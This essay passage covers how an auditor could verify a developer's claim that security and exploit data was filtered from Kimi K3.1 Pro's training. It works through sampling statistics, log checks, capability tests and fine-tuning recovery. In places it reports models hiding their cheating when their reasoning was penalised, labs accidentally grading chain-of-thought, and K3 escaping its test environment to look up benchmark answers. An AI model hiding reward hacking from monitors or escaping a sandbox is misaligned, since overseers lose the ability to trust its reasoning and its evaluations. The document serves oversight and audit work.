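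Measuring the miss rate is harder here than for sensitive chats because the harmful documents are much rarer. Suppose a collection of a billion documents originally contained a million that teach people how to attack computers, and the filter caught 95% of them. A random sample of 10,000 documents taken before filtering would contain only about ten of the harmful ones. Even if the filter caught all ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%. An auditor could more practically gather several hundred exploit guides from other sources, including some in Chinese and Russian, and count how many the filter catches. The result would apply only to similar documents, so the auditor would still have to examine the documents the filter left in the collection.

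### Sampling a billion documents

In this hypothetical, the filter left 50,000 harmful documents among roughly a billion. An auditor who reads a random sample of 3,000 should expect to find 0.15 of them. The chance of finding none is:

(1 − 50,000 / 1,000,000,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.86

So the sample would look clean about 86% of the time. By the rule of three, a clean sample of 3,000 would still be consistent with as many as a million harmful documents. The collection held that many before filtering, so the auditor could not rule out the possibility that the filter had no effect.

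A larger sample would help, but the auditor would need to read about 60,000 documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful document. Estimating the number of harmful documents to within 10% would require reading almost eight million, far too many for people to read.

Targeted search makes the harmful documents much easier to find. The auditor could search for names of well-known attack tools, the catalogue numbers that security researchers give to software flaws, and text copied from public exploit databases. Suppose these searches return 200,000 documents, 40,000 of which are harmful. That is one in five, compared with one in 20,000 in the whole collection. Reading 20 randomly chosen results would give the auditor a 99% chance of finding at least one harmful document.

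Reading 300 of the search results would give a reasonable estimate of how many are harmful. If 60 were harmful, the full set of results would probably contain between 31,000 and 49,000 harmful documents. The auditor could then show that the filter had missed many harmful documents and ask Moonshot to explain examples.

The search would not lower the upper limit, though. It missed 10,000 harmful documents, perhaps because they were in an unexpected language or contained only code. To find out about documents the search missed, the auditor has to sample from the other 999.8 million, and even if a sample of 3,000 were clean, there could again be up to a million harmful documents. Targeted search can quickly disprove a claim that a dataset is clean, but only random sampling can put an upper limit on how many harmful documents remain, so an auditor needs both and should report the two results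 separately.

The auditor may not need to sample the reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot AI writes that this training covered "hundreds of downstream domains", but there should be far fewer tasks than documents, and engineers must have catalogued the tasks to run them. The auditor can search the entire catalogue, paying particular attention to security exercises filed under general coding.

### Comparing the plan with the logs

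A perfect filter achieves nothing if the training program reads the unfiltered files. Training can easily depart from the plan, as an accident Google disclosed in October 2026 shows. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the company had applied a penalty, meant to discourage shortcuts, to the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Google's policy is not to penalise this reasoning, because the model may learn to hide its cheating instead of stopping.

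Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives figures for a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

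An auditor could have found the training system's error by checking which text the grading program received. Google's policy alone would have led them to assume that no such penalty existed, and if they had monitored only the reasoning, they would have thought the model was cheating less.

Other leading developers have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the system that assigned rewards. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a smaller amount of Opus 4.6's reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that OpenAI's graders could read the reasoning of some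 recent models during training. OpenAI found that this had not made the models' reasoning less useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed.

None of these accidents involved a data filter, but a similar mistake could easily defeat one. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the auditor should trace the released weights back through every saved copy to K3, and list the files that the training program read at each stage. The total number of tokens read should match the number in the filtered collection. If the collection contains 900 billion tokens and the logs show that the program read 950 billion without repeating any, at least 50 billion came from outside the collection.

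### Testing the model before and after

Moonshot deserves some credit for reporting scores with and without the removal, since Maier calls such comparisons rare. But if the test has only 21 tasks, the difference is just two exploits. If the two versions were equally capable overall and performed differently on only those two tasks, there would still be a one in four chance of the released version doing worse on both. With 84 tasks, the same percentages would mean a difference of eight, and the chance of the released version doing worse on all eight would be one in 256. The auditor therefore needs the number of tasks and the result of every attempt.

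The size of the gap also depends on the three-attempt limit. If every task were equally hard, the released model would succeed a little over 42% of the time on a single attempt, and the other version about 54%. Both would solve over 99% of the tasks within ten attempts. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the gap would probably shrink more slowly, but an attacker with the weights can try as often as the hardware allows.

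A fair comparison should also separate the effect of removing security data from the effect of removing data in general. Moonshot could train a third version, removing an equal amount of ordinary coding material instead. If that version also scored about 81%, the content of the removed data would not explain the drop. Training another version would be expensive for a model with nearly 3 trillion weights, so the test would have to use a smaller model.

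The tasks should be new, and the model should have no internet access. Constantin notes that in August K3 escaped its test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot's test used flaws that were already public, and someone may have published working exploits for some of them.

Government testers have measured both models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write a complete exploit when given a flaw. Running ExploitBench on K3.1 Pro in the same way would allow a before-and-after comparison that does not depend on Moonshot's test.

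The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested K3.1 Pro on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new networks, though neither model completed the institute's hardest one. This fits Moonshot's claim to be some months behind the best closed models, but it also means that the removal left a great deal of hacking ability in a model that anyone can download. The comparison can't show how much more the model could have done without the removal.

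### Whether filtering lasts

Fine-tuning may restore some of what the filter removed. Research on filtering is fairly encouraging about this, but the models studied were quite different from Kimi. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes experiments on models with 6.9 billion weights, about 1/400 as many as K3. Filtering knowledge related to biological threats out of the pre-training data took less than 1% of the computing power that training required. It kept the models from acquiring this knowledge about as well as existing post-training safeguards could suppress it, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

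The filtered models also resisted attempts to put the knowledge back through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. They did much better than the models in the unlearning experiments, where retraining on some forgotten facts brought back most of the others. It seems to be harder to teach a model knowledge it never learned than to restore knowledge it was trained to forget.

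The models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. The researchers suggest combining filtering with circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing when the model starts to produce harmful content.

K3.1 Pro will probably be easier to restore than those models. Moonshot didn't filter its pre-training data for this release, and K3 could already write some exploits. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept, whereas someone planning a biological attack may need particular facts. In its test, Moonshot supplied the source code and a hint in the prompt, and filtering training data offers little protection against information provided that way. These factors may help explain why the removal lowered the score by only 9.5 points.

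The weights are public, so an auditor can test this without Moonshot's permission by fine-tuning the released model on 100, then 1,000, then 10,000 security exercises and measuring its score each time. If 100 exercises brought the score back to 90.5%, the removal would hardly slow a competent attacker. If it took 10,000 exercises and a large computing budget, the removal would at least keep the extra ability from people with few resources. No such test of K3.1 Pro is publicly known.

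### What an auditor could sign

The wording of the opinion should depend on what the auditor saw. The table assumes that each test went well for Moonshot and uses the hypothetical collection of a billion documents.

| Access | An honest opinion |
|---|---|
| Public statements | "Moonshot says it removed security-related data from two stages of training. We have not tested this claim." |
| The published weights | "The released model can write working exploits, at the rates we report. We cannot tell whether Moonshot removed any data." |
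| Documents and interviews | "Moonshot decided on the removal before this training began and defined what it covered. We have not checked that engineers carried it out." |
| Samples of the final data, the logs and both versions of the model | "We found no harmful documents in a random sample of 60,000, so at 95% confidence fewer than 50,000 remain in the collection. The removal lowered the model's score on our tests. We relied on Moonshot to give us the right files and logs." |
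| All the data, fingerprints made before training, and reruns of parts of the training | "The files match those fingerprints, and our reruns are consistent with Moonshot having trained the released model on them. Our searches found no harmful documents. This opinion does not cover K3's pre-training data." |

At every level, the auditor should say what counted as harmful and report how well the released model can still hack. Even the last opinion would not justify telling a hospital or a bank that Kimi K3.1 Pro is safe, because the model could still solve 81% of Moonshot's exploit tasks after a removal that went exactly as planned.
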